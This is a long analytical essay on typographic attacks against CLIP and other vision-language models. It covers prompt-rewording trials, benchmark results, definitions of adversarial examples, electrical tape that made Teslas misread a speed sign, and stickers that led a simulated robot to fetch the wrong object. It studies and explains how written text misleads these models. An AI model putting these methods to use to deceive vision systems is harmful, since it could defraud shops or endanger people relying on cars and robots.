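Rewording a prompt can improve a model's answers by changing what the user is asking, and with it the right answer, or by helping the model answer the same question, much as "take your time" helps a person with a sum. Researchers tend to report both as the effect of a better prompt, but only improvements that come from making the question clearer support the view that CLIP answered "iPod" because the question was unclear.

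### The prompt trials of March 2021

People began rewording CLIP's captions within a week of OpenAI's blog post. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine-learning research, published one announcing a "super easy fix" for the attacks. Noa Nabeshima, who credited Kilcher with the inspiration, then wrote captions that were more explicit about the difference between a thing and its written name, and tried them on ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP.

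Nabeshima admitted that the new wording failed on some of OpenAI's pictures. Nabeshima also suspected that it might work only for paintings, texts and symbols, and asked readers for an example of another kind, but guessed that the technique would work in general with larger versions of CLIP and better prompts.

Shah relied on the thread and the video when he concluded in the Alignment Newsletter that CLIP "does know" about the apple. But Nabeshima had found the captions by experimenting on pictures that were known to cause trouble. Anyone who keeps rewording captions until a handful of examples come out right will usually succeed, so the captions needed testing on pictures that hadn't been used to choose them.

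### More explicit captions for CLIP

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, ran such a trial on 500 ImageNet pictures. They printed a random wrong class name on each picture and had CLIP choose between two captions, one with the right name and one with the printed name. Then they gave it four captions. For a picture of a cat with "dog" printed on it, the longer list would be:

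- an image of a cat with the word "dog" written on top of it
- an image of a dog with the word "dog" written on top of it
- an image of a cat
- an image of a dog

They report that the longer list improved results by 30% for a smaller version of CLIP and 58% for a larger one. The larger gain for the larger model fits Nabeshima's guess.

As with the apple, a longer list can't make plain "cat" score higher than plain "dog". So for every picture that the longer list corrected, "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on top of it" must have scored higher than the other three captions.

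That caption is also the only one of the four that contains both "cat" and "dog", so a model that treated captions as bags of words would choose it. Cheng and colleagues did not include the reversed caption, which could have exposed such a model. They conclude that CLIP "itself is not flawed" and that the captions were at fault. Their result supports the smaller claim that the vector for such a picture carries information about the cat as well as the word.

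The longer list also requires the user to know which false word is in the picture. If any of *n* class names might be printed on any of *n* kinds of object, covering every combination takes *n*² captions, plus *n* for pictures without writing. That is 110 captions for ten classes and 1,001,000 for ImageNet's thousand. These captions would still not cover other words, such as "beetle" in Noever and Noever's experiment. A separate program could read the word first, which would cut the list to 2,000 captions, but CLIP would then depend on that program to read the writing.

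Cheng and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of a picture that contribute most to a chosen score. For the cat with "dog" printed on it, the animal's face contributed most to the score for captions mentioning a cat, and the printed word contributed most to the score for captions mentioning a dog. When a caption described a word instead of an image, the highlighted area moved towards the printed word.

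They interpret this as the captions guiding the image encoder's attention, but that can't be literally true in CLIP, because the image encoder never receives the captions. Grad-CAM works backwards from the score for each caption, so it can produce different maps from the same image vector. The maps still suggest that CLIP's responses to "cat" and "dog" came from the correct parts of the picture. However, they come from only a few examples, and they show that the information was present, not that CLIP could keep the two roles apart.

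### Clear questions that a model still answers from the text

Generative models accept instructions in ordinary words, so they are better for testing the ambiguity argument. Cheng and colleagues built a test of 1,570 pictures with questions that asked the model to name an object, give an object's colour, count things, or use everyday knowledge. They printed a wrong answer on each picture and had the model choose a lettered option.

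Unclear questions can't explain the accuracy that LLaVA 1.5 lost on colour and counting. "What is this?" may be vague, but someone who asks how many chairs are in a room is clearly not asking for a number printed on the photograph. When a false answer was written in the picture, the model's accuracy fell by 30 percentage points on the colour questions and 34 on the counting questions.

Cheng and colleagues then tried prompts of increasing length. The longest had LLaVA write a detailed visual description, look again for details the description had missed, and then give an answer "unaffected by typographic texts".

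| Kind of question | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with it | Points lost, plain prompt | Points lost, longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 97.8% | 35.6% | 62.2 | 11.3 |
| Colour | 89.5% | 59.5% | 30.0 | 5.6 |
| Counting | 74.4% | 40.0% | 34.4 | 18.7 |
| Everyday knowledge | 88.3% | 45.7% | 42.6 | 20.0 |
| Average loss | | | 42.3 | 13.9 |

The longest prompt removed about two-thirds of the average loss. It helped as much with colours, where the question was already clear, as with naming objects, where the question might have been ambiguous. It helped least with counting. If the prompt worked by removing ambiguity, it should have helped most where the original question was most ambiguous, but it did not.

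The shorter prompts make it possible to separate the effect of clearer wording from the effect of having the model describe the picture.

| Prompt | Average points lost |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 42.3 |
| Focus on the visual aspects | 31.6 |
| The same, "unaffected by typographic texts" | 30.1 |
| Describe the picture, then answer | 24.1 |
| The same, "unaffected by typographic texts" | 15.7 |
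| Describe it, look again, then answer | 18.2 |
| The same, "unaffected by typographic texts" | 13.9 |

Instructions that only made the question clearer cut LLaVA's loss on this test from 42.3 to 30.1 points, so a fair estimate is that a little under a third of the loss came from ambiguity in the question. This estimate could be too high, because wording such as "focus on the visual aspects" may also help when the model had already interpreted the question correctly.

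Telling LLaVA to ignore text removed only 1.5 points when it answered immediately, but 8.4 points when it described the picture first. A person who had misunderstood the question wouldn't need to describe the picture for the correction to work. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the description gives the language model information about the scene in words, which it can use along with the picture to answer. This seems plausible, and it differs from clarifying what the user meant.

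The 13B version of LLaVA 1.6 behaved similarly, losing an average of 32.8 points under the plain prompt and 11.3 under the version of the longest prompt that doesn't mention typographic text. The 34B version lost only 16.3 points under the plain prompt, so using a larger language model reduced the loss nearly as much as giving the smaller one the longer prompt.

### Words matter more when they could answer the question

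The question also influences which words can mislead a model. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) replaced the misleading text in 1,810 pictures with other words. Some replacements were possible answers to the question and others were unrelated to it. Within each group, some agreed with the picture and some didn't. For the question "What color is the cloth on the drying rack?", any colour would be a possible answer, whether or not it matched the cloth.

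Lu and colleagues tested two generative models, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. When the replacement word was a possible answer to the question, accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher if the word agreed with the picture. When the word had nothing to do with the question, accuracy was about the same whether or not the word agreed with the picture. With words unrelated to both the question and the picture, accuracy was close to what the models achieved without any misleading text.

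These models already ignore some text depending on the question, but they seem to choose what to ignore by its topic. A sensible reader would also notice that a colour word printed on a photograph doesn't describe the cloth unless it is on the cloth's own label. *Selective reading*, which means using text when the question calls for it and not otherwise, requires noticing this too.

### An image encoder that takes instructions

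Mao, Lin and Chu (2026), in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, built an image encoder at Google that, unlike CLIP's, takes the question along with the picture. They call it LIVE and started from SigLIP and SigLIP 2, Google's relatives of CLIP. It works as follows:

1. The text encoder turns the question into a vector.
2. An added layer converts that vector into a form that the image encoder can process alongside the pieces of the picture.
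3. The image encoder processes the two together and produces a single vector.
4. The program compares this vector with the vectors of the possible answers and returns the closest.

If *f(x, q)* is the vector for picture *x* and question *q*, and *g(a)* is the vector for answer *a*, the model's probability that the answer belongs to that picture and question is

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(t\, f(x,q) \cdot g(a) + b)\big)}$$

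where *t* and *b* are numbers that the model adjusts in training. Unlike the softmax in CLIP, this formula scores each answer separately. The probabilities needn't add up to 1, so the model can give every answer on a bad list a low value.

To train the encoder, Mao and colleagues had Google's generative model Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions and answers about ImageNet pictures, which produced about 16.4 million combinations of picture, question and answer. A picture appeared with several questions that had different answers, so an encoder that always gave it the same vector would do badly. When they trained the encoder with the uninformative request "Caption the image." instead of the specific questions, its score on a separate test of questions about photographs fell from 67.4% to 13.1%.

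Mao and colleagues demonstrated the result with heat maps of an apple labelled "iPod". When they asked for the text, the map highlighted mainly the label, and when they asked for the fruit, it highlighted the apple. The maps are for one picture, but they are a more direct test than the maps of CLIP because, unlike in CLIP, the question enters the image encoder.

They also measured the effect on many ImageNet pictures by placing a sticker with a wrong class name in the middle of each. They compared the original SigLIP 2 with their retrained version, which received the instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?". On similar pictures, they tested whether the models could name the written word instead of the object.

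| Test on pictures with a wrong name added | Original SigLIP 2 | LIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 48.31% | 51.48% |
| Names the written word | 10.48% | 38.99% |

Object recognition improved by 3.17 points with the instruction to ignore the text, much less than the 28.51-point gain in reading. Mao and colleagues attribute the improvement in object recognition to simply adding the prompt. But the scores being compared come from different encoders, one of them retrained on millions of questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. That would require testing the retrained encoder with and without the instruction.

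The small gain may also understate how well LIVE disregards text, because retraining seems to have made it worse at classifying ordinary pictures. One version scored 49.32% on ImageNet without an instruction and 68.18% with "Classify the main object.", the best wording that Mao and colleagues found. Accuracy on pictures with added text was about 17 points below that 68.18%. The comparison is loose, because the instructions differ and the versions may too, but it suggests that the encoder misclassified about a quarter of the objects it could otherwise name, even with an instruction to ignore the writing. Some of those errors presumably occur because the sticker covers part of the object.

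It's also unclear how often LIVE changes its answer to suit the question. If both tests used the same pictures, it answered both questions correctly on at most 39% of them, its score when asked for the word. The true figure could be much lower, because the two scores add up to only about 90%. An encoder that didn't use the question could get the same scores by naming the object in half of the pictures and the word in most of the others. The heat maps and the experiment with "Caption the image." make this unlikely, but a count of pictures with both answers right would settle it.

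Mao and colleagues suggest a possible reason why instructions don't work better. Their system relies on an existing text encoder, and such encoders often handle negation and complicated requests poorly, so they recommend simple, direct questions. If the encoder registers "text" but not "ignoring" in "Ignoring text, what is the object?", the instruction could even direct the model towards the writing. "What fruit is this?" avoids this problem because it excludes the note without mentioning it.

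### Warning newer models about the text

Lu and colleagues also tested four generative models from 2024 and 2025 with a two-step warning from a 2025 paper by Qraitem and others. The model first checks the picture for suspicious text or logos, then answers the question with its findings available.

The test used 8,558 pictures with misleading text, including SCAM's handwritten and digital notes and the false captions from the 2024 test by Qraitem and colleagues. The table gives results for the notes and the captions separately, except in the last two columns, which cover corrected errors and spoiled answers across all the pictures. A "corrected error" is a picture that the model got right without the text, wrong with it, and right again after the warning. A "spoiled answer" is one that the model got right despite the text but wrong after the warning.

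| Model | Handwritten notes: plain, then warned | False captions: plain, then warned | Errors corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 89.7%, 96.6% | 17.1%, 19.0% | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 8B | 92.9%, 86.9% | 11.3%, 14.4% | 19.9% | 13.0% |
| InternVL3.5, 8B | 78.7%, 89.4% | 4.5%, 10.7% | 29.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1%, 99.7% | 54.8%, 50.8% | 18.8% | 7.0% |

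Even with the warning, 71% to 81% of the damage caused by the text remained. GPT-4.1-mini was slightly less accurate overall with the warning (71.9%) than without it (72.7%).

These totals depend heavily on the false captions, which make up 54% of the pictures. On the handwritten notes, the warning removed about two-thirds of Qwen2.5-VL's errors and half of InternVL3.5's. It nearly doubled LLaVA-OneVision's errors, from 7.1% to 13.1%, perhaps because the request to inspect the text drew more attention to it. GPT-4.1-mini made hardly any errors on the notes with or without the warning, which is some evidence that the plain question was clear enough for a capable model to interpret as intended.

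This warning leaves the model to judge which text is suspicious rather than ordering it to ignore text, so the model may still trust a believable caption. That partly excuses the models, but the corrected errors in the table come only from pictures that the model had named correctly without the caption. In those cases it could recognise the object, or at least guess it from the options, and it switched to a wrong answer when the caption was added. An unconditional instruction to answer from appearance alone would be a cleaner test for these four models.

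The choice of prompt remains a weakness of such tests. Westerhoff and colleagues tried a second, "safer" prompt on SCAM but still list their reliance on simple prompting as a central limitation. They suggest that using several prompts could give a more reliable measure of a model's resistance.

### Having the information and using it

Ambiguity doesn't seem to be the whole cause of these errors. LLaVA 1.5 gave printed numbers as answers to counting questions, even though the questions were clear. It also still lost 30 points, down from 42, when the prompt told it to focus on what it could see and to be unaffected by text. The results for LIVE and the four newer models also suggest this, but less clearly, because LIVE involved retraining and the tests of the newer models used believable captions.

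Some of the remaining loss occurs because the added text hides part of the picture, not because the model reads it. This can't be the main cause of LLaVA's losses on colours and objects, because the longest prompt removed over 80% of them even though the text still covered the same part of the picture.

The prompts did help, though. On the same pictures with the same false text, LLaVA 1.5's average accuracy was 45% with the plain prompt and 78% with the longest one. So for about a third of the pictures, apart from some lucky guesses, the image encoder's output must have contained enough information for the right answer, but LLaVA didn't use it with the plain prompt. The same thing seems to happen in CLIP when a longer caption beats the short ones.

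In this sense, Shah was right that CLIP "does know" about the apple. This matters for repairing such a model, because getting a model to use information it already has is easier than teaching it to recognise objects. It matters less to a user. Someone who asks how many chairs are in a room and gets the number printed on the wall has received a wrong answer, even if three more sentences of instructions could have produced the correct count.

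A successful prompt shows that a model had the information it needed, but a failed prompt doesn't show that the information was missing, because a different prompt might have worked. Better wording might recover some of the 13.9 points that LLaVA still lost. But if that wording worked by making the model examine the image more carefully, and not by telling it something new about what the user wanted, the original question was already clear enough.

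## When following a written label counts as a robustness failure

Researchers who call typographic attacks a robustness failure claim that someone changed the picture in a way that should not have changed the model's answer, but did. This claim is narrower than saying the model made an error, and it depends on already knowing the right answer for the changed picture. Every definition of an adversarial example relies on such a reference answer, though it isn't always obvious where that answer comes from.

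### What the definitions take for granted

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, broadly define an adversarial example as an input that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". It may look strange and needn't resemble any earlier input. The apple with the note qualifies if "iPod" is a mistake, which is the point in dispute. The definition also requires intent. Bai and colleagues' system mistook a dry cleaner's for a tobacco shop because it picked up the word "cigarettes", but nobody had put the word there to mislead a computer, so that picture isn't an adversarial example even though the error is of the same kind.

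Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) state the broad definition formally in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They assume a "labeling oracle" *O* that gives the true label of any picture or marks it as impossible to label. For a classifier *f*, an adversarial example is any input *x\** that someone creates so that *f(x\*)* differs from *O(x\*)*. In their experiments, groups of people served as the oracle. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) also uses an oracle that stands for human judgement.

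Consulting people about every picture is slow, so most researchers study a narrower version. They start with a picture *x* that the classifier gets right and look for a changed picture *x\** such that

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert x^* - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The double bars denote the size of the change, and *ε* is the largest size allowed. The oracle no longer appears in the formula, but only because these researchers assume that a change within the limit never alters the right answer.

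Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) make the assumption explicit in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. They count a changed picture as adversarial only if it is still the kind of input the classifier is for, its true label hasn't changed, and the classifier gets it wrong. It is hard to defend CLIP by saying that apples with false notes aren't the kind of input it is for, because OpenAI trained it on assorted web pictures.

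*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest in which attackers can submit any picture and a model must answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Because there is no starting picture to supply the correct answer, at least three people judge each submission, and it counts only if all of them are certain. They must also confirm that nothing covers the object and that it is real, not a toy or a painting. Under these rules, a model that confidently answered "bird" for a bicycle standing next to a sign reading "bird" would lose. If the sign hung on the bicycle, the judges should reject the picture because the sign hides part of the object. The apple with the note would probably be invalid for the same reason, but most of the photographs in SCAM could count because the notes are beside the objects.

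*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses the most common human answer as the reference. For an attack to succeed, that answer must be the same before and after the change, and the classifier's answer must differ from it. The paper also assumes that the original picture has exactly one correct label. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by pushing the model from one valid answer to another, such as from "desk" to "monitor" on an ImageNet picture that shows both. Finally, people must not perceive the changed picture as more modified than an ordinary one. A photograph of a real sticky note on an apple might well meet this condition, because the photograph is unedited. The same word added by computer would be easier to spot as a modification.

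### Three places to get the right answer

The reference answer can be what a person says the object is, as in SCAM, where volunteers named the objects. It can be the answer that whoever deployed the classifier wanted. Or it can be the class or caption that most probably goes with such a picture in the training data.

The table applies each standard to some of the earlier cases. The entries for the training data are guesses, because nobody outside OpenAI can count the captions.

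| Picture and use | A person's answer | What the owner wanted | Most probable from the training data | Standards by which the answer from the text is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple with "iPod" note, checkout camera | Apple | Apple | Probably "iPod" | Person, owner |
| The same apple, found by searching one's own photographs for "iPod" | Apple | A match for "iPod" | Probably "iPod" | Person |
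| Apple with "Gala" sticker, checkout camera | Gala apple | Gala apple | "Apple" or "Gala" | None |
| Bottle printed "shampoo", shop catalogue | Shampoo | Shampoo | Shampoo | None |
| Shampoo bottle refilled with conditioner, at home | Shampoo | Conditioner | Shampoo | Owner |
| Shop front with "Bakery" sign, street map | Bakery | Bakery | Bakery | None |
| Closed "iPod" box, stockroom | iPod | iPod | iPod | None |
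| The same box, recycling plant | Box, or iPod box | Cardboard | iPod | Owner, perhaps person |
| Dog with "$$$" printed over it, answer "piggy bank" | Dog | Dog | Dog, or something about money | All three |

The person and the owner usually agree, except when the owner's purpose is unusual, as at the recycling plant, or when the text misleads people too. People would call the refilled bottle shampoo, so a classifier that did the same would pass a test based on human answers. But the owner would still wash their hair with the wrong liquid.

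By the standard of the training data, following a word that names something is seldom an error. Answering "piggy bank" is an error, and so is answering with a seller's web address from the corner of a photograph, because captions rarely repeat such things. But if the training data alone decided what was correct, no fault in the data could ever cause an error. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that was trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals and did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there. For a scan with a given token, its answer may well have been the most probable one in the training data, but a doctor wants to know about the patient's lungs.

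What the owner wanted is the most defensible standard, because a wrong answer matters in light of what the system is for. It is also the hardest to test, since most models have many owners with different purposes. Human answers are a good substitute as long as people can see what the owner needs to know, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine, for instance, the aim may be to do better than people.

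### Why guarantees about tiny changes don't cover writing

Some classifiers come with a mathematical guarantee. Zhang and colleagues built one for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and proved that for at least 87% of the test digits, its answer stays correct under any change that shifts each pixel by at most 0.4, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white.

Dark ink on white paper changes pixels by nearly the full range, so a guarantee that covers only small changes to each pixel doesn't cover a written word. Raising the limit doesn't help. If each pixel can change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, anyone can turn any picture into the same grey square, because every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey. The classifier gives that square a single answer, so the guarantee could hold only for pictures of that one class.

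A limit on how many pixels may change, by any amount, seems to suit added writing better. The words that Goh and colleagues added to photographs changed 7 to 8.5% of the pixels. But Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, about 2.6% of an MNIST image. If a classifier that correctly labels the 3 were guaranteed to keep its label when up to 8.5% of the pixels change, it would have to label the 5 as a 3 too.

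The size of a change to writing is a poor guide to whether the right answer has changed. On a speed limit sign, for example, the text is the very thing the classifier has to report. CBS News, in *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, reported that technicians at the security firm McAfee put black tape across the middle of the first digit on a 35 mph sign. The right answer was still 35, but the camera in two 2016 Teslas misread the sign as 85, and the cruise control accelerated. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, a person driving by would almost never notice the alteration.

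Suppose the road authority replaces the 3 with a 4. This may change no more of the sign than the tape did, but the right answer is now 45, and a camera that still reported 35 would be wrong. If a prankster instead covered the sign with a perfect copy of an 85 mph sign, drivers and a good camera would both read 85, but the legal limit would still be 35. The camera would have read the sign correctly, but the car would need another source for the legal limit, perhaps a map.

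Gilmer and colleagues mention a more ordinary case, pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. A detector that reports a stop sign on a shirt has recognised the sign, but the car shouldn't obey it. The note on the apple resembles the shirt more than the taped sign, because CLIP read the word correctly but the word didn't change what the object was.

Under a better measure of change, a harmless note would be a small change and a new number on a speed sign a large one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that devising such a measure is as hard as the classification itself. If every picture were closer to all pictures with the same true label than to any picture with a different one, a program could classify any new picture perfectly by comparing it with one known example of each class and choosing the closest.

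Muthukumar and colleagues propose an approximate measure. For each picture, they use training pictures from other classes to estimate which directions of change lead towards a different label, and they rate a change by how far it goes in those directions. Blur, noise and compression get low ratings even when they alter many pixels a lot. Their evidence covers only these ordinary distortions, not added words, but their method also lets the user mark the regions of a picture where changes matter. The operator of a sign reader could mark the number on the sign, and a fruit shop could mark the fruit. The measure would then include the user's decision about which text counts, which can't be calculated from the pixels.

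### Reacting too much and reacting too little

A classifier can change its answer when it shouldn't, or keep its answer when it should change it. Tramèr and colleagues call inputs that exploit the tendency to change "sensitivity adversarial examples" and inputs that exploit the tendency to stay put "invariance adversarial examples". In an invariance example, the classifier's answer stays the same,

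$$f(x^*) = f(x), \quad O(x^*) \neq O(x), \quad \lVert x^* - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

although the right answer has changed and the new picture still has a clear label.

Tramèr and colleagues made such examples by taking an MNIST digit, finding the most similar training picture of a different digit, and copying over as few of the differences as they could. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, the automatic method succeeded on 37 of 100 digits, and 88% of the alterations by hand succeeded.

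The next table shows how often several classifiers agreed with people about the digits that people had come to see as different ones.

| Classifier | Unaltered digits | Altered by up to 0.3 | Altered by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no defence | 99% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS, designed to resist pixel changes | 99% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS, a variant of ABS | 99% | 0% | 8% |
| Network trained on attacks of up to 0.3 | 99% | 0% | 16% |

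The defended classifiers did worse than the undefended one throughout, though the exact percentages mean little because each is based on a few dozen digits at most. In a separate comparison, Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained to withstand larger changes also agreed with people less often.

The model with the 87% guarantee shows the problem most clearly. On the 100 automatically altered digits, including those whose label people hadn't changed, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the answer wouldn't change, even when it should have. Muthukumar and colleagues say more generally that robust accuracy, the usual score for such classifiers, measures stability and not correctness.

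Models can make the same two errors with written labels. A model reacts too much if it calls a clock a taxi because of a sticky note that reads "taxi". It reacts too little if it still answers "shampoo" after a factory changes both a bottle's contents and its printed label to conditioner. SCAM and ImageNet-T measure only the first error.

Defences against pixel changes reduce one error but increase the other because they rely on a measure that doesn't track the picture's meaning. A model that works out what a piece of text refers to need not make this trade-off. It could ignore the note beside the clock and still use the print on the bottle.

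### The case for calling it a failure

People who look at the apple with the note still see an apple, so by the human standard the model should still have classified it as one.

The note's visibility doesn't matter for security. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. They describe people who illegally stream a boxing match and crop or re-film the picture to get past copyright detection. Viewers notice the cropping but don't mind, because they can still watch the fight. Gilmer and colleagues call this a content-preserving change, and so is putting a note on an apple, since it is plainly still the same apple. An attacker would also have to avoid suspicion if a cashier were there to notice the trick, but not at an unattended checkout.

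A written label also lets an attacker aim for a particular wrong answer. Following earlier work, Gilmer and colleagues distinguish such targeted attacks from attacks that succeed with any wrong answer. A customer who writes "onions" on a bag of saffron can try to get the price of onions from a checkout camera, with no equipment and no knowledge of the model. Draping a cloth over the bag may confuse the camera, but the customer can't choose what it will answer. Writing a label doesn't always work, but a thief can try several words.

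The camera's owner wanted to know what was in the bag, so "onions" is wrong even if it would make a plausible caption.

### The case against, and the replies

Fort reserves the term "traditional adversarial attack" for small changes to the pixels, and some of his experiments suggest that such changes work differently from stickers. He altered the pixels of a "DEER" sticker on one picture to push CLIP towards "automobile", then moved the altered sticker to other pictures. In his examples, CLIP went back to naming the actual object. The pixel changes had lost most of their effect and had also damaged the word. An unaltered sticker usually works on any picture, and anyone who can read can predict the answer it will produce. When he alternately added "TRUCK" stickers and pixel changes towards "dog" to a picture of a cat, CLIP's answer followed whichever came last.

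This is a good reason to give typographic attacks their own name, but it doesn't make them less harmful. An attack that works on any object and needs only a pen is a greater threat to the classifier's owner than one that a specialist must compute for each picture.

Another objection is that the model's task was never to identify the object. If a thief sticks the barcode from a bag of rice on a steak, the scanner reports rice and the shop loses money. Yet nobody says the scanner made a mistake, because its job is to read barcodes. Gilmer and colleagues note that a person with no knowledge of machine learning can defeat a self-driving car's sign detector by knocking over a stop sign. An attack can succeed without any error by the model, and on this view CLIP correctly did its job of matching images to captions.

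If someone uses a caption matcher to identify fruit and it reads a label instead, the fault arguably lies with the person who gave it that job, not with the model. This is a fair defence of CLIP when it is given only a list of class names, but a weaker one for models that understand questions. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that 35 of 47 models did clearly better when asked for the written word than when asked for the object in the same pictures. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that written colour words still interfered when the question was about the colour of the ink, though the amount of interference depended on how specific the prompt was.

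The most substantial objection is that writing really does predict what things are. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, provide the theory for it. They consider two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and define a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to a picture. A feature is useful if, averaged over pictures *x* with their labels *y*,

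$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

for some positive number *ρ*, which means that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above some positive *γ* even when an attacker picks the worst change *δ* from an allowed set *Δ*:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, whether robust or not.

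Take shampoo as +1 and conditioner as −1, and let *f* be +1 if the bottle reads "shampoo" and −1 if it reads "conditioner". If there are equally many bottles of each and 98% are labeled correctly, the average of *y · f(x)* is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, out of a maximum of 1. If *Δ* allows only tiny pixel changes that leave the word legible, the average stays at 0.96 and the word is an excellent robust feature. If *Δ* lets an attacker swap the labels, the worst case is −1 for every bottle and the word is useless. Whether text is a robust feature therefore depends on what the attacker may do. The formula keeps *y* fixed while the picture changes, so it applies to someone who swaps labels but not to a factory that changes both the label and the contents.

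Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether classifiers pick up real information that people can't see. They altered pictures very slightly so that a classifier gave a wrong answer, then labelled each picture with that answer. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled. A new classifier trained on it still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, so the slight changes must have contained patterns that correlate with the classes. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to such changes is a "human-centric phenomenon", because standard training doesn't favour the features that people use.

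Other researchers dispute how far this goes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether such patterns are useful, since if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular trained network. Typographic attacks are clearly not bugs in this sense, because the same notes misled most of the 99 CLIP-type models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested. Writing is also a less disputed example of a predictive feature than the invisible patterns, because people rely on it too.

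The theory explains why models follow text, but it doesn't show that they are right to. Ilyas and colleagues still treat reliance on such features as a vulnerability, which they expect to remain until training explicitly discourages it. How strongly a word indicates what an object is also depends on the object, as with the shampoo bottle and the apple.

Geirhos and colleagues call a decision rule a shortcut if it works on pictures like those in training but fails under changed conditions where the intended rule would still work. In their illustration, a network was trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It learned the positions instead of the shapes, and failed when the shapes moved. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the network could not have learned from them which one its makers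 wanted. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have clear expectations.

CLIP's training pictures didn't settle whether it should classify objects by writing or by appearance. Which rule is the shortcut depends on how the conditions change. If the new pictures carry false labels, a classifier that relies on writing fails. If manufacturers redesign their packages but keep the names on them, a classifier that relies on appearance fails, while one that relies on writing still works. SCAM tests only the first kind of change. That choice is reasonable where somebody has something to gain from a false label, as at a checkout, and less so for holiday photographs.

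### A robot that fetches the sticker

When an owner tells a robot to bring an object, there is little doubt about what the owner wants. For *Not What You Asked For*, Ali Iranmanesh and Peng Liu of Pennsylvania State University ran experiments with a simulated household robot that has to find a named object, pick it up and put it down in a given place. The simulation has 1,199 of these tasks, called episodes.

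The robot's own object detector, DETIC, doesn't react to written words in this way, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to it. They did this because other robots already rely on models like CLIP, and they first confirmed that written words could mislead EmbCLIP, a CLIP-based navigation system that others had built. In the modified robot:

1. DETIC finds the objects in view and cuts out a picture of each.
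2. CLIP computes the cosine similarity between each cut-out and the name of the goal object.
3. If the best similarity is above 0.28, the robot treats that object as the goal, whatever DETIC took it to be.
4. The robot stores the label in a three-dimensional map, which it then uses to decide where to go and what to grasp.

Without stickers, CLIP gave the wrong objects similarities of 0.17 to 0.25 and the right ones 0.28 to 0.30, so the threshold separated them. Iranmanesh and Liu then placed a sticker naming the goal object on a table, chair or floor along the route, closer to the robot's starting point than the object itself.

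The analysis included only the 59 of 1,199 episodes in which the robot, with no sticker present, either completed the errand or failed at the last step, putting the object down. In 860 of the excluded episodes, the robot had not found the object.

| Episodes without a sticker | Number | Wrong thing picked up when a sticker was present |
|---|---|---|
| Robot completed the errand | 10 | 7 (70.0%) |
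| Robot failed only at putting the object down | 49 | 33 (67.3%) |
| Together | 59 | 40 (67.8%) |

In 37 of the 40 cases, the robot picked up the sticker. In the other three, it took a knife lying in front of the sticker because CLIP detected the word in the background of the cut-out. In seven episodes it delivered the wrong object to the destination. In the 19 episodes where the attack failed, the robot behaved as it had without the sticker. Iranmanesh and Liu attribute these failures to poor viewing angles or an obstructed view.

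These are clear errors by the person's and the owner's standards, since a piece of paper with "cup" written on it is not a cup. The only defense of CLIP is that its task was to score how well a cut-out matched the word "cup", and that the designers were wrong to treat the score as proof of identity. That criticism of the design is correct, but the system still gave a knife to someone who asked for a cup.

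The study differs from the apple experiment because the robot usually picked up a bare sticker, so no object's appearance competed with the word. The robot also usually encountered the sticker before the real object. The 67.8% therefore measures how often a word alone was enough to pass the threshold, not how often a word outweighs the sight of a cup.

The rate also comes from only 59 simulated episodes, with a robot that Iranmanesh and Liu had modified to be vulnerable. They correctly call the rate exact for those episodes, but another 59 of the same kind could plausibly give a rate from about 55% to 78%.

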